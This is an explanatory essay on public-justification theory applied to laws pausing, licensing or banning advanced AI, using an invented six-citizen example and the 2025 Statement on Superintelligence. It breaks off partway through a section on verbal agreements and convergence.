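# Can AI restrictions be legitimate when citizens accept them for different reasons?

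## Public justification and the five kinds of reason for restricting AI

Public justification is the idea in liberal political philosophy that a law backed by penalties is legitimate only if every person subject to it has sufficient reason, from her own point of view, to accept it. Philosophers have applied it to many issues, including religious exemptions, marriage policy and environmental rules. It also bears on proposals to pause, ban or license the development of advanced artificial intelligence, because their supporters have very different reasons. Some fear for future generations. Others want to defend a religious view of the human person, their jobs or their country's security, and some simply think it reckless to go ahead. These supporters may agree on little besides the rule itself, which the state would enforce against everyone.

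Legitimacy here means the moral permissibility of imposing a rule by force, which is distinct from the rule's popularity or good effects. Writers on AI often use the word differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), for example, equates legitimacy with recognition, the public's judgment that those in power exercise it rightfully. A government could win such recognition by lying to its citizens, but that would not give it moral permission to coerce them.

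### Why coercion needs a justification

A licence requirement for training large AI models is coercive, because a developer who trains one without a licence must pay a fine and may go to prison if she keeps refusing to comply. Liberal philosophers ask what entitles anyone to do this to her, since they start from the premise that people are free and equal, with nobody naturally under anyone else's authority. Her neighbours have no right to order her to stop, so a legislature they elected needs some further justification for doing so, and the fact that they are a majority does not obviously provide one.

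Earlier theories based legitimacy on consent. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau wavered between actual consent and the consent rational people would give, but by Kant's time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the hypothetical standard had become dominant. Requiring actual consent is too demanding, since somebody will always refuse a law out of obstinacy or confusion.

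Disagreement is a problem for the other obvious justification for enforcing a law, which is that the moral case for it is correct. John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to set the terms of this debate, argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that democracies will always contain diverse religious and moral outlooks, and that only oppression could hold a whole society to one of them. He called such outlooks comprehensive doctrines when they cover much of life, as Catholicism and utilitarianism do. If competent people continue to disagree about these doctrines, telling a dissenter that the law is right leaves her with only the threat of enforcement as a reason to obey. Charles Larmore, one of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, thinks that ruling people by threat alone treats them as mere objects, and that respect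 requires principles they have as much reason to accept as we do. Other philosophers start from justice, civic friendship or social trust and reach much the same requirement.

Many of these philosophers add a presumption in favour of liberty, so whoever interferes must justify doing so. People who want to stop a developer from building a model must therefore justify the restriction to her, without her having to show that the model is worth building.

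Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked how anyone could choose the values that AI systems follow without some people imposing their views on the rest, and concluded that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Laws restricting AI raise an older and more direct form of this question, because some people would be using courts and police to impose their views on others.

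### The public justification principle

A coercive law *L* passes the test of public justification in a public *P* if and only if each member *i* of *P* has a sufficient reason, *Rᵢ*, to endorse *L*. The subscript matters because it allows citizens' reasons to differ.

A reason is sufficient for someone when considerations she accepts favour the law and nothing else she accepts defeats them. It need not be sufficient for anyone else. Whether she has a reason does not depend on whether she has heard it or claims to hold it. Theorists therefore idealise, which means that they ask what a citizen would accept if she were better informed and reasoning well. Suppose a man opposes a licence requirement because he wrongly believes it would outlaw the spellchecker on his phone. His objection does not count against the law, since he would drop it once he learned what the law covers. Gerald Gaus, the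 leading theorist of the convergence view, limits idealisation to what a person would believe after a respectable amount of good reasoning from her own commitments. With perfect information and flawless logic, the idealised citizen might reach conclusions that the real one has no reason to care about.

Theorists also differ over which laws need public justification. Rawls confined the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and let citizens vote on ordinary legislation according to their wider convictions. He might therefore not require it for an ordinary licensing scheme for AI developers, but might require it for a ban on a whole field of research, because such a ban touches basic liberties. Larmore, Gaus and Jonathan Quong apply the requirement to coercive laws much more generally, so in their view a licence, a pause and a ban all need public justification.

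### Consensus and convergence

Philosophers disagree more deeply about what sort of reason can count as *Rᵢ*. Rawls and Quong hold the consensus view, still the dominant one, that only reasons all citizens can share or assess may justify a coercive law. Gaus and Kevin Vallier hold the convergence view, that a law may be justified to each citizen by a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates convergence with a trade between someone who has apples and wants bananas and someone who has bananas and wants apples. Each has good reason to swap even if he finds the other's tastes baffling. Convergence theorists accept shared reasons but deny that a law needs them.

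Philosophers grade reasons by how much citizens must have in common to recognise them. A reason is *shareable*, the most demanding grade, when citizens can see by common standards that it is a reason for every one of them. Suppose an advanced model could help a small group make a weapon that kills thousands, and testing models before release would lower the danger. Everyone has an interest in not dying in such an attack and can check the claim about testing against ordinary evidence.

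An *accessible* reason also counts as a reason by common standards, but only for the person who holds it. Two engineers might read the same published safety tests. One concludes that developers cannot yet control their systems and supports a pause, while the other thinks the risk is tolerable. The second engineer does not share the first one's reason, but he can see, by standards of evidence they both use, that it is a respectable reason for her to hold.

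A reason is *intelligible* if other citizens can see that it counts as a reason by the standards of the person who holds it, even if they don't share those standards. For example, a believer may support a ban on attempts to build artificial minds because she holds, on the authority of scripture, that only God may create minds. Her atheist neighbour gives scripture no authority, but he can follow her reasoning and see that by her own standards she has a reason to back the ban. He could not do this if she only expressed disgust at computers, because she would have given him no reasoning to follow.

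Rawls (1997) thought intelligibility far too weak a requirement. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* gives the example of Michael Servetus, who could understand perfectly well why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. But Calvin could not offer a reason that Servetus, as a free and equal citizen, might reasonably accept. The example does less damage to the convergence view than it may seem to, because on that view an intelligible reason justifies a measure only to the person who holds it. Calvin's reason justifies the burning to Calvin, but Servetus has no reason of his own to accept it, so the burning fails the convergence test as well.

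The case for letting such reasons in is that shutting them out is itself a way of treating people unequally. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, argues that a shared-reasons requirement discriminates against many groups, communities of faith among them, and that convergence shows more respect both for reasonable disagreement and for individual liberty. (Whether religious reasons may support law is a long dispute of its own.)

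Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, borrows Andrew Lister's distinction that consensus theorists want unanimity on reasons, while convergence theorists want unanimity on decisions. The consensus view is therefore stricter about what may count as a reason but, in practice, less strict about who has to agree with the result. For Rawls, when officials and citizens argue in good faith from public reasons, the law that the majority then enacts binds even those who think it a mistake. A ban on training the largest models could be legitimate on these terms even if many citizens judged it, on balance, unwise. For a convergence theorist, the ban would be legitimate only if those citizens also had sufficient reason to accept it.

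### What convergence is not

Rawls's *overlapping consensus* is the idea most easily mistaken for convergence, because it also involves people agreeing for different reasons. In his model case, a religious believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill, and a third citizen with no wider doctrine behind her politics all affirm the same conception of justice. Gaus built on this part of Rawls. But Rawls's citizens agree on a whole set of principles for society's basic institutions, covering rights, liberties and fair opportunity. They then argue about particular fundamental questions from these shared principles, without looking into one another's doctrines for justification. Convergence theorists instead apply the unshared reasons directly to the individual law. A coalition whose members agree on a pause in AI development and on nothing deeper is therefore not an overlapping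 consensus.

A *modus vivendi* is a truce. Rawls compares it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims, each of which keeps the terms while that serves its interest and is ready to break them if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on this basis. Both believed that a ruler ought to suppress heresy, and either side would have abandoned toleration if it had become dominant. Rawls tests an arrangement by asking whether a group would still support it if its own power grew. A trade union and a defence lobby would fail this test if they both backed a licence requirement only because neither was strong enough to get the law it really wanted. A convergence justification depends instead on whether each citizen has sufficient reason to accept the rule. That reason may be a moral conviction that would survive any shift in power, or it may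 be something weaker, so whether such agreements last is a separate question.

Majority support is easier to distinguish from public justification, although people in politics confuse the two all the time. If four in five citizens favour a ban, the convergence theorist still asks whether the fifth has sufficient reason to accept it. Conversely, a law could poll badly because most people have misunderstood it, even though each citizen has sufficient reason to accept it.

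### Five families of reason

The reasons people have for restricting AI fall roughly into five families, and one person may well hold reasons from several.

- A *longtermist* wants governments to slow or stop advanced AI until the risk of human extinction is low, because she gives great moral weight to the people who may live in the far future.
- Someone with *religious* reasons wants limits on machines that imitate or replace human beings, because he believes that God gave human beings a dignity and a calling that no artefact should take over.
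- Those with *labour* reasons want the law to restrain the automation of work, because they expect to lose wages, bargaining power and a recognised place in society along with their jobs.
- *Security* reasons belong to people who want to keep the most capable models, and the chips that train them, away from hostile states and criminals who could use them for weapons or cyberattacks.
- On *precautionary* grounds, a citizen wants developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, because she thinks uncertainty is itself a reason to wait when the possible harm is grave and irreversible.

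These families of reasons do not all support the same law. Wanting to keep chips from a rival state gives a country no reason to slow down its own laboratories, and might give it a reason to speed them up. Precautionary and longtermist reasons both favour a pause but differ on who is at risk. A precautionary citizen may be thinking only of herself and her children.

The five kinds of reason also differ in how shareable they are. Protection from attack and the wish to avoid a disaster in one's own lifetime are among the most shareable. A worker's fear for her livelihood can usually be put in terms of fair opportunity or a fair share of income, which Rawls counted among the political values open to everyone. A reason drawn from scripture is only intelligible, and longtermist reasons are harder to classify.

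### Longtermism under the two views

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the standard argument in three steps. The welfare of future people matters, however distant they are. There may be a vast number of them. And some things people do now, such as lowering the risk of extinction from AI or engineered pandemics, predictably affect whether those people will exist and how their lives will go. One estimate they report, which they advise readers to treat with great caution, puts the expected number of future people at 10¹⁴ even if humanity never leaves Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today.

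Suppose that a pause on advanced AI would cut the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million. The pause would save 8,000 lives in expectation if we count only the roughly eight billion people now living, and a hundred million if we also count the 10¹⁴ future lives. A restriction that seems too burdensome for the sake of 8,000 lives may seem well worth it for a hundred million.

A consensus theorist would probably exclude the larger figure. Rawls considered utilitarianism a clear example of a comprehensive doctrine, since utilitarians apply one principle to everything from private conduct to the law of nations, and he kept such secular doctrines out of public reason as well as religious ones. Longtermists need not be utilitarians, and Schmidt and Barrett base the argument on a weighty duty to do good, which can coexist with other duties. But the argument for preventing extinction for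 the sake of the far future is easiest to make if adding more happy people makes the future better, which some philosophers deny. It arguably also requires the yearly risk of extinction to fall to a very low level after the next century or so, since otherwise humanity would probably die out before most of those people were born. Competent people continue to disagree about claims of these kinds.

A more modest concern for the future than the longtermist's may be shareable. Rawls described society as a system of cooperation over generations. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties in Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, would care greatly about reducing existential risk. They argue that this would give the parties reason not to insist on democracy,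 which departs from Rawls's own view. Schmidt and Barrett suggest more simply that efforts against extinction may already be publicly justified, since extinction would kill the people who are alive now. On their argument, the 8,000 lives are enough to justify the restriction publicly. The longtermist may get a pause, though perhaps a shorter or cheaper one than her own calculation supports.

On the convergence view, she can use her whole argument. A neighbour who thinks that merely possible people have no claims on anyone can still see that, by her standards, she has a reason to want the pause. The test therefore counts her as having sufficient reason, and nobody may dismiss her support as sectarian. But her neighbour needs a sufficient reason of his own, and if the hundred million expected lives carry no weight by his standards, they carry none in the justification the state owes him. The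 strength of her reason cannot make up for the weakness of his, because the test considers each citizen separately. Most theorists also exclude future people from the public to whom the state owes a justification, so future people's welfare counts only through living citizens who care about it.

Longtermists might reply that when the stakes are this large, restrictions that would ordinarily be illegitimate can become legitimate. Schmidt and Barrett consider this argument, which Ross Mittiga has made about grave emergencies in the case of climate change, and expect most theorists to reject it. Few philosophers believe that a state can gain legitimacy by doing enough good, though many accept that it can lose legitimacy by acting very unjustly. If the emergency argument fails, a longtermist who wants to ban advanced AI would have to find reasons for the ban in commitments that her fellow citizens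 already have.

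## How the convergence test works, with an example

Whether the longtermist can find such reasons depends on how her fellow citizens would compare a ban with the alternatives, including having no law on the matter. Gaus devised a procedure for making this comparison, and Schultz-Bergin reports in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (2021) that most convergence theorists have more or less adopted it. A philosopher or legislator can run it as a thought experiment about moderately idealised versions of real citizens, who appreciate the reasons that their real counterparts have. Gaus calls these idealised citizens Members of the Public in *Précis*, a short summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*.

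### From a list of options to a law

The procedure starts from a list of options on a single matter, always including the option of having no rule. Deciding what counts as a single matter takes some judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoking ban and a corn subsidy, which Gaus would justify separately because neither has much effect on the other. But he would consider two measures together if doing so changed someone's ranking and the overall result. For example, if a worker would accept a licence requirement for AI developers only alongside a retraining fund, the two measures probably belong on one list.

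Each Member of the Public then ranks the options by comparing them two at a time. Schultz-Bergin compares this to an eye test, where people can judge a lens only against another, and gives the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Aly is a vegan, Barry wants steak, and Chris mostly wants company. If they name only their favourites, Aly and Barry won't agree. But Barry might well prefer a vegan dinner with his friends to no dinner with them. If so, he has sufficient reason to accept the vegan restaurant, even though it is far from his first choice.

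The test eliminates any option that even one person ranks below having no rule. Theorists call that person's reason a *defeater*. Options are compared with having no rule because free and equal people have no natural authority over one another, so where they lack a common rule each may act on her own judgment. In the restaurant case, having no rule means that the friends go their separate ways. Aly would choose that over a restaurant specialising in exotic meats, even though she would give up the company as well as the food, so that restaurant is eliminated. People in ordinary politics often threaten to walk away from a deal that they would in fact accept, but Schultz-Bergin stresses that such a threat is not a defeater.

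Having no rule does not mean chaos. As Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, points out, people may still coordinate through social practices, and they merely have no law on which to base claims against each other. (Theorists dispute where exactly the baseline lies for a given law.)

The last step removes any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, because nobody has a reason to keep it. For example, it would remove a licence requirement that made applicants file every form in triplicate, because everyone would prefer the same licence without the extra copies.

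In symbols, write *x* ≻ᵢ *y* when citizen *i* ranks *x* above *y*, and *N* for no rule. An option *x* is in the *eligible set* if and only if

- *x* ≻ᵢ *N* for every citizen *i*, and
- there is no option *y* such that *y* ≻ᵢ *x* for every citizen *i*.

The order in which the theorist applies the conditions doesn't affect the result. If everyone ranks an option above an eligible one, everyone also ranks it above *N*, so an option that fails the comparison with *N* can't eliminate one that passes it.

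*Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reproduces an example of Gaus's in which four people each have a different favourite among four proposals. Two of the proposals are ruled out because at least one person thinks each is worse than having no law. All four people have conclusive reason to choose between the remaining two, including the people whose favourites were ruled out. So a proposal can be acceptable to everyone even when people disagree about which is best.

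When more than one option remains eligible, some procedure must pick one. Lister agrees with Gaus that the procedure need only be reasonable. If citizens had to agree on the best procedure, they would disagree about procedures instead of laws. According to Schultz-Bergin, however, the procedure does need its own public justification, so a dictator could not make a law legitimate by picking it from the eligible set. Gaus also thinks that a society can settle on one moral rule gradually, without an agreed procedure, as more and more people come to follow it. That may work for a custom such as queueing, but a legislature must enact a licence requirement, so the example below uses a vote.

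### Six citizens and four options

Suppose that a country is deciding what to do about the training of the most advanced AI models. It has four options.

- **N, no rule.** Developers may train what they like, subject to the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and so on.
- **R, reporting and audits.** Developers must tell a regulator what they are training and let auditors in, but need nobody's permission to continue.
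- **L, licensing.** Nobody may train such a model without a licence, which the regulator grants only to developers who pass its safety tests.
- **B, a ban.** Nobody may train such a model at all.

Six fictional citizens rank the options. Five hold reasons from the five families, and the sixth is a patient who hopes AI will find a cure for her disease. Their rankings are also invented, and only polling could show how real people would rank such rules.

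| Citizen | Ranking, best first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | B, L, R, N | Each stricter rule lowers the risk of extinction further |
| Religious citizen | B, L, R, N | Nobody should build artificial minds, but some control is better than none |
| Worker | L, B, R, N | A licence could carry conditions that protect jobs, while a ban would also take away tools he uses |
| Precautionary parent | L, R, B, N | Developers should show that a model is safe, and a ban goes too far but is better than no control |
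| Security hawk | L, R, N, B | A licence would help to keep models away from enemies, but a ban would hand the lead to hostile states |
| Patient | R, L, N, B | Audits cost little time and a licence rather more, but a ban would end her hope of a cure |

All six citizens rank R and L above N, so both options pass the comparison with no rule. The ban, B, fails because the hawk and the patient each have a defeater, even though it would beat N by 4 to 2 in a straight vote. The longtermist may think the patient's reason, which concerns her own life, is trivial beside the survival of humanity. Her reason still defeats the ban, because the test doesn't involve weighing one citizen's reason against another's.

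The last cut leaves both R and L in the eligible set, because the patient prefers R and the other five citizens prefer L. If she agreed with them, R would drop out and L would be the only option left. The two options go to a vote, which L wins by 5 to 1, enough even if the constitution required a four-fifths majority. The patient is outvoted, but she cannot complain that the others are merely imposing their will on her, because by her own standards a licence requirement is better than no rule.

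Supporters of the ban might try to answer the two defeaters. An exemption for medical research could satisfy the patient, and a treaty binding hostile states to the same ban could satisfy the hawk. If both citizens then moved B to third place, just above N, the ban would join the eligible set and the legislature could legitimately enact it. But it would still lose to L by 4 to 2, because the worker, the parent, the hawk and the patient would prefer licensing.

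A law that passes the test may also create an obligation to obey it. Gaus's own principle requires each citizen to have reason to accept the law as binding, so that she has such an obligation. He allows readers who find this too ambitious to substitute a weaker principle, which requires only that each citizen have conclusive reason to accept that enforcing the law is morally permissible. He says the rest of his analysis would still stand. Under the weaker principle, the state may fine a developer who trains a model without a licence, but she might do nothing wrong by resisting.

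### A seventh citizen

If a programmer who ranks the options N, R, L, B joins the other six, every proposed rule has someone who prefers no rule to it, so the eligible set is empty. R and L would each beat N by 6 to 1 in a vote, but the state may not enact either. Convergence theorists accept that one person can defeat a law even though nobody can impose one alone. Their critics reply that holdouts like the programmer would block almost every law.

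A theorist would ask for the programmer's reasons before counting his ranking. He may have heard that the auditors would publish his source code. If R doesn't allow that, and he would accept R once he knew this, his idealised ranking is R, N, L, B. Correcting his mistake makes reporting and audits (R) the only member of the eligible set. The licence requirement (L), which would have won the vote without him, remains ineligible because he still ranks it below no rule (N).

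His views might also be inconsistent. He may believe that the state should never inspect a private laboratory, yet rely on its inspections of the factories that make his medicines. An idealised version of him would notice the conflict, but the theory does not guarantee that he would resolve it in favour of audits. He might instead decide that he had been wrong to rely on the factory inspections.

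Schultz-Bergin holds that moderate idealisation removes proposals that depend on denying that everyone is free and equal, and may remove some defeaters for the same reason. For example, the others could disregard the programmer's objection if he opposed all three rules because he thought clever people were entitled to put stupid people at risk.

Suppose he has none of these faults. He has read the bill and a fair amount of safety research. He believes on reflection that the state should not supervise what people do with their own computers, and he accepts some extra danger in exchange for that freedom. It would be hard to dismiss him as unreasonable. Cato Unbound's *Drawing the Baseline* (2011) takes Gaus to want a generous standard, which might include anyone of ordinary sanity who is not obviously set on doing evil. Moderate idealisation does not change this man's ranking, so he still has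 a defeater for the bill.

A convergence theorist could still argue that the programmer may have a reason to want audits. Gaus argues that people who disagree about almost everything else can all see themselves as agents with aims to pursue, and that as agents they all have reason to demand freedom and protection from harm. Schultz-Bergin uses this argument to suggest that even an idealised libertarian would probably support some basic welfare provision, since nobody can pursue aims while starving. Similarly, an AI-assisted attack that killed the programmer would end his projects. But Schultz-Bergin grants that such reasons must compete with a person's other commitments, so a man who values his independence highly enough, and thinks an attack unlikely enough, could still rank N first.

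### Why Gaus and Vallier idealise only moderately

A theorist could try to remove the programmer's defeater by idealising further. *Full* or *radical* idealisation credits each citizen with flawless reasoning and all the relevant information. This standard is attractive because the reasons people would recognise with perfect knowledge seem a better guide than the ones they recognise now. Fully informed people would also probably agree more. The programmer would know whether developers were about to lose control of their models, the hawk would know whether hostile states would race ahead during a ban, and the patient would know whether a cure was coming, so much of their disagreement might disappear.

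Lawmakers don't know these things either, so they couldn't say which rule fully informed citizens would agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that full rationality may not make sense for finite beings, who don't have time to work through all their beliefs and values. Convergence theorists also object, as Schultz-Bergin reports, that heavy idealisation makes citizens so alike that they become, in effect, one person. The theory would then assume away the disagreements it was meant to respect.

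This reflects a difference over who is owed a justification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quong thinks the state owes it only to an idealised constituency of reasonable people, because he sees the aim of justification as making fundamental political ideas consistent with one another. Gaus thinks the state owes it to real people, and uses their idealised counterparts only to find out what reasons the real ones have. Vallier likewise sees the aim as respectful and equal relations between real people. A real programmer arrested under the restriction would find little comfort in knowing that an idealised version of him, with none of his convictions, would have approved of it.

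Gaus and Vallier also reject the other extreme, *justificatory populism*, which takes citizens as they are. Under populism, a legislature would have to ask all citizens for their reasons before it could know whether it may act. Moderate idealisation requires adequate but not perfect information and reasoning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that what counts as "adequate" may vary with the occasion, so that designing an institution demands better reasoning than planning a family holiday. That does not settle how much safety research the programmer must have absorbed before his objection counts. If the experts all agreed about the dangers of advanced AI, a theorist could reasonably expect the idealised programmer to know what they know. Where they disagree, he can be well informed and still side with the optimists. Moderate idealisation will therefore remove fewer defeaters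 to AI laws than to a law requiring seat belts, whose benefits no competent person disputes.

### Why more coercive laws are harder to justify

On Gaus's view, more coercive laws tend to be harder to justify to everyone, and the ban's failure is one example. Members of the Public weigh each law's benefits against its drawbacks, and Gaus counts coercion itself as a drawback. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, a critique of his economic views, recounts his comparison of a person's options to railway tracks. He says high taxes make many of the routes so expensive to follow that the state has effectively closed them.

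The state backs all three rules with penalties, but they restrict the developer to different degrees. Reporting and audits (R) add a small burden, and she can continue her work as long as she reports it. Licensing (L) lets the regulator decide who may continue, so she may have to stop. A ban (B) forces her to stop. It also takes away the chance for others to gain from her work, which is why the patient objects to it.

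Gaus's method requires only rankings, but made-up numbers help show how the tendency arises. Suppose rules R, L and B have degrees of coercion *c* of 1, 3 and 9, and three fictional citizens agree that the rules' benefits *b* are 2, 4 and 5. The citizens differ only in the weight *w* they give to coercion. Each scores a rule at *b* − *wc*, gives N a score of zero, and ranks the options by score.

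| Weight given to coercion | Score of R | Score of L | Score of B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | L, R, B, N |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −8.5 | R, N, L, B |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | −22 | N, R, L, B |

A person with a weight of 0.5 ranks the options as the precautionary parent does. A weight of 3 gives the programmer's ranking, and 1.5 gives his ranking after he learns that the auditors will not publish his code. As the weight rises, the ban falls below N first, at about 0.56, followed by the licence at about 1.33 and audits at 2. A ban therefore ranks above N for everyone only if every citizen is fairly relaxed about coercion, while audits can do so even if some citizens dislike coercion a good deal. A more varied population is more likely to include someone who would accept only the mildest rule.

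The pattern depends on benefits growing more slowly than coercion, and some people will deny that they do. Lister quotes a passage in which Gaus imagines a citizen called Betty, who thinks that the real benefits of coercion begin only at higher levels. A longtermist might think the same about AI. If she believed that audits and licences would only persuade the public that the danger was under control, she might rank the options B, N, L, R. If she replaces the longtermist in the original six, the eligible set is empty even without the programmer, because she has a defeater for both of the milder rules, and the hawk and the patient still have theirs for the ban. The licence requirement passed only because the original longtermist was willing to accept something milder than a ban.

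Gaus concludes from this tendency that the test permits a wide range of liberal economic systems, though not socialism, and favours those with a smaller state. *On two critics of justificatory liberalism* (2010), his reply to Lister and Steven Wall, describes the result as a theory of limited authority and limited government.

The test assumes that someone can tell which of two laws is more coercive. Gaus expects heavier taxes to lead to more evasion and so more policing, but *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* cites cross-country studies in which evasion falls as tax rates rise. It suggests that compliance depends partly on whether people think the system is just. By the same reasoning, a ban on AI training that most developers thought was right might need less policing than an audit rule they despised.

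The critique also borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that a state coerces people when it protects property as well as when it redistributes it. A state that makes a man give his second house to a homeless woman coerces him, but a state that lets him keep both houses coerces her by threatening to arrest her if she moves into either. This argument is strong against anyone who thinks untaxed property involves no coercion, but it supports AI restrictions much less. With or without a ban, the state will arrest a neighbour who breaks into a data centre to cut the power. The ban gives her nothing that the law previously kept from her, so it adds a threat against the developer without removing one against anyone else.

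Schultz-Bergin offers a more promising way to argue that a restriction might not increase coercion overall. On this account, a law against racial discrimination can reduce total coercion because it limits the coercion that private people already exercise by shutting others out of jobs and places. Supporters of licensing might say that it likewise limits developers who endanger the public without asking. But exposing someone to a risk does not obviously coerce her, since it need not force her to do anything or remove any of her options.

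Even if everyone agreed that L is more coercive than R, the test would still face Lister's question of why the state should have to justify the first amount of coercion to everybody but additional coercion only to a majority. On an *incremental* version of the test, a law passes only if everyone prefers it to having no rule and to every less coercive rule. R would pass because all six original citizens prefer it to N. L would fail because the patient prefers R. There would be nothing left to vote on, and the patient would get her way against the other five.

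Gaus rejects the incremental version because he thinks it confuses being better than no law with being the best law. The patient has already taken into account all the coercion licensing involves and still ranks it above N, so in his view the state has justified all of that coercion to her. Lister replies that someone in the patient's position need not claim that R is best. She can accept that the others reasonably prefer L and still ask for a reason to accept the extra coercion, one that holds from her point of view as well as theirs.

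The presumption in favour of liberty seems to apply to the extra coercion as much as to the rest, so it is hard to see how it entitles Gaus to refuse her request. But granting it has a serious drawback. Lister observes that the more finely a theorist distinguishes degrees of coercion, the closer the most libertarian of the reasonable citizens comes to being a dictator. He would rather return to the consensus view and ask for unanimity only on reasons.

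## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: did the signatories agree to the same thing?

The six citizens in the example all ranked the same four options, but in politics people often declare support for a restriction before anyone has written it out in enough detail to rank. A prominent case is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all tasks. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

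More than 1,000 people had signed the statement when Fortune (2025) reported its launch, and the AI Safety Newsletter soon reported over 50,000 signatures. The count on the statement's own website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters listed the statement with 134,015 signatures.

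The signatories are unusually varied. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

### Why they signed

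A paragraph of context above the statement lists worries from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and human extinction. People could sign because of any one of them. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes several signatories on their reasons.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, argues that requiring adequate safety measures is not too much to ask, because developers themselves see a significant chance that their technology will cause human extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, says creating superintelligent machines is unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked at the US National Security Council, wants developers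 to be sure that a technology as lethal as humanity cannot escape human control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, which he says is what the big companies really mean by superintelligence.

Most of these reasons are shareable, or nearly so. None of the signatories quoted in the release mentions the vast number of people who might live in the far future, and Russell's argument doesn't depend on them. Moore's charge of immorality may rest on his faith, which would make it intelligible but not shareable for people outside that faith, but the convergence view allows such reasons.

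### Who has to prove what

Under ordinary law, a developer may build a new system until somebody shows that it breaks a rule or causes harm. The statement would reverse this by prohibiting developers from building superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely. Such rules are called precautionary. For example, medicines law requires a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

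The presumption in favour of liberty puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a developer. It requires lawmakers to have a sufficient reason, from each citizen's point of view, for having a rule at all. A rule that meets this requirement may then put the burden of proof on the developer, by demanding evidence of safety, without conflicting with the presumption.

Simple arithmetic shows why a citizen might want such a rule. Let *B* be what she would gain from having superintelligence now instead of later, *D* what she would lose in a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe. Going ahead is worth it to her only if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pD*, that is, if *p* < *B*/(*B* + *D*). If she thinks *D* is 99 times *B*, she should refuse any risk of 1 in 100 or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and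 colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. On that estimate, she has good reason to insist on waiting.

The patient from the earlier example would weigh the risk differently. If she expects to die without a cure and considers only herself, delay is the irreversible harm, *B* may be almost as large as *D*, and she could rationally accept a risk of nearly one in two. But Moore, the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, all signatories, say that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence, and Moore wants companies to develop tools for curing diseases rapidly. If he is right, the patient would lose little from a prohibition. Her objection still holds if the tools that could save her turn out to need abilities close to those the law forbids.

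### What public buy-in adds

Even if scientists one day agreed that developers can control a superintelligence, that would not address Robinson's fear for our common humanity or Moore's belief that building one is wrong. If scientific consensus were the only condition, both would have signed a prohibition that scientists could end without them. The second condition gives people like them a say. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK", and Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say in decisions about its future.

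But buy-in in the everyday sense means popularity, and a popular policy may still lack public justification. The statement also requires buy-in only for lifting the prohibition, not for imposing it. A convergence theorist would reverse this requirement, because the state must justify coercion to each citizen for as long as the coercion lasts and needs no special permission to stop. Suppose scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, so the patient ranks the prohibition below having no rule, but 60% of the public still dislike the idea of superintelligence. The prohibition would presumably stay under the statement's terms, but it would have become illegitimate on the convergence view, because the patient has a defeater that the majority's dislike cannot outweigh.

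A defender of the condition could reply that building a superintelligence is itself an exercise of power over everybody, so it is the developer who owes the public a justification. Scher and colleagues give this some support by warning that one to ten people might control such a system. The reply is strongest while no law stops those few people from using the system to dominate everyone else. But if developers owed each person a justification, strong majority support would not be enough to supply it, so the reply implies a stricter condition than the statement sets.

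Buy-in would also be hard to measure. In a poll that the Institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and controllable. These people might buy in as soon as scientists agreed that it was, which would make the second condition redundant for them. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the 95% may include people who want fast, regulated development and people who have no opinion.

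### One sentence, several rules

Convergence theorists allow citizens to have different reasons, but the reasons must all support the same rule. Sudarshan explains in *Verbal Agreements and the Pressure of Instability against the Convergence Conception* that these theorists mean rules for specific issues and contexts, such as individual laws, rather than general principles. They think people with limited powers of reasoning are more likely to agree on a specific rule. Gaus adds that people who cooperate need rules precise enough to show who is cheating.

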